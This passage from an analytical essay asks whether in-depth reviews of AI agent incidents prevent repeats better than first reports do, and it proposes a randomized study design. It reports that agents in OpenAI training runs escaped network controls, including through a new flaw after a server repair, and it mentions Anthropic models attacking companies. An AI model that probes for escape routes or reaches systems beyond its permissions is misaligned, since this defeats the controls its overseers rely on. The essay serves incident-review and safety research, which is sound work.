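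This looks like a repeat, since an agent again reached an outside system that OpenAI's controls should have kept out of reach. There are at least four possible explanations, and they reflect very differently on the August review:

- OpenAI had not yet installed the relevant control.
- It had installed the control, but not for that kind of training run.
- The control was in place and the agent found a way past it.
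- The review had overlooked a cause that the two incidents share.

Only the last is clearly a failure of the review. The first would be a failure to carry out its recommendations, or a sign that 25 days wasn't long enough. Readers can't tell them apart unless OpenAI says which of its planned controls covered that run on 20 September.

A single repeat is also statistically weak evidence that the new measures failed. Suppose agents had been escaping about once a month on average, and the measures halved that rate. The chance of at least one escape within 25 days would be about 34%, compared with about 57% if the measures had achieved nothing. An escape in that period is therefore less than twice as likely if the measures did nothing as it is if they halved the rate.

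The number of incidents also depends on the number of runs. If a company runs its agents ten times as often, a fix that removes 90% of the risk from each run leaves the total unchanged. Better monitoring can also make a successful review look like a failure, because the company will notice escapes it would previously have missed.

OpenAI reacted differently in September than it had in June. It stopped the run and then paused far more work than the incident involved. The company may have learned from the earlier alert, but by September it was also under pressure from the press and the Senate, so the review may not explain the change.

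OpenAI's repair of its package server in early July worked, but it didn't prevent another escape. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Less than two days later, agents got out through a different flaw. If agents escape again by a new route after a review has identified their tendency to look for a way out, this is more worrying than a single new bug, because it suggests that the company's remedy for that tendency isn't working.

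### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Organisations choose which incidents to review, and they tend to choose the ones with the most to teach. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) studied the review committees in 20 departments of a French hospital. In one year, the committees looked at 1,707 events, analysed 91 of them in depth and decided on 206 corrective actions. The 5% they analysed may well have had more to find than the rest. If so, the success of those analyses overstates what reviews would achieve across all incidents.

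Choosing the worst cases for review also makes reviews look better at preventing repeats than they are. If a company holds a review after its worst month for incidents, the next month will probably be better whatever the company does, because most months are better than the worst one.

Reviewers usually know how the incident ended, and this affects what they see as a mistake. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases. Some read a version in which the patient suffered temporary harm, and others read one in which identical care led to permanent harm. The share who considered the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. Reviewers of a serious AI incident may similarly list many "failures" that nobody would have remarked on if the agent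 had done no damage.

A review that lists more causes than a report isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra causes may be wrong or irrelevant. Anthropic's first explanation of why its models attacked real companies came from a review, and the company later withdrew it.

Reviews also have more time and money than first reports. Quinn Emanuel had four months and interviewed 88 people, while whoever completed Cruise's first report had a day. Some of Quinn Emanuel's findings may have come from its method, but anyone with that much time and a large budget would probably have found a good deal. Comparing a rushed report with an expensive review therefore doesn't show whether interviews, debriefs or outside investigators were worth having, because the extra findings may have come only from the extra work.

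No published study appears to have compared reviewed AI incidents with similar ones that were only reported. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although other high-risk industries track them routinely. Without a record of all the events, researchers can't tell how unusual the reviewed ones are or how often any of them recur.

### A study that could settle it

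A good test would separate the search for causes from the prevention of repeats, because each requires a different comparison.

To test whether reviews find more causes, several developers could give researchers a random sample of their incidents, including near misses. Three separate teams would then investigate every incident:

| Team | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Report only | The formal report as the company filed it |
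| Report and records | The report, the logs and transcripts, and as many working hours as the review team |
| Full review | The same records, plus a debrief with the people involved |

The middle team's result matters most. If that team does as well as the full-review team, time and records explain the benefit, and companies could skip interviewing staff like Dana. If the full-review team does better, the difference must come from talking to people.

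Each team would write its proposed causes and fixes in the same format. Independent judges would score them without knowing which team wrote them or how serious the incident was, and would count false causes as well as true ones. The judges could ask for reruns to check claims about the agent's behaviour, but they would have to check accounts of staff decisions against messages and alert logs, which is less conclusive. The researchers could also stage some incidents with causes they had planted.

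This design can't measure repeats, because a company can apply only one set of fixes to each problem. To measure them, the researchers would randomly assign incidents to two groups, and the company would base its fixes on the report alone in one group and on a full review in the other. Everyone would agree beforehand on what counts as a repeat, such as an agent crossing the same kind of boundary within a year, and the researchers would count repeats per million runs to allow for growth. They would search all transcripts for repeats in the same way. If they relied on staff reports instead, a good review might appear to increase repeats, because staff would have learned what to look for.

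If 20% of problems recur within a year after a report alone, and a review halves that, the study would need about 200 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's collection in May had 44 in total. The study would need more incidents if the two groups influenced each other, which is likely when a single fix, such as closing a network connection, protects every team in the company. Assigning whole teams instead of single incidents to each group would reduce this problem but require an even larger study.

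No responsible company would skip a full review of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face for the sake of an experiment. The researchers would have to review every serious incident and limit random assignment to near misses and minor incidents. They would then learn less about rare disasters than about everyday failures. But companies have far more everyday failures, and it is for these that they most need to know whether a review is worth the effort.
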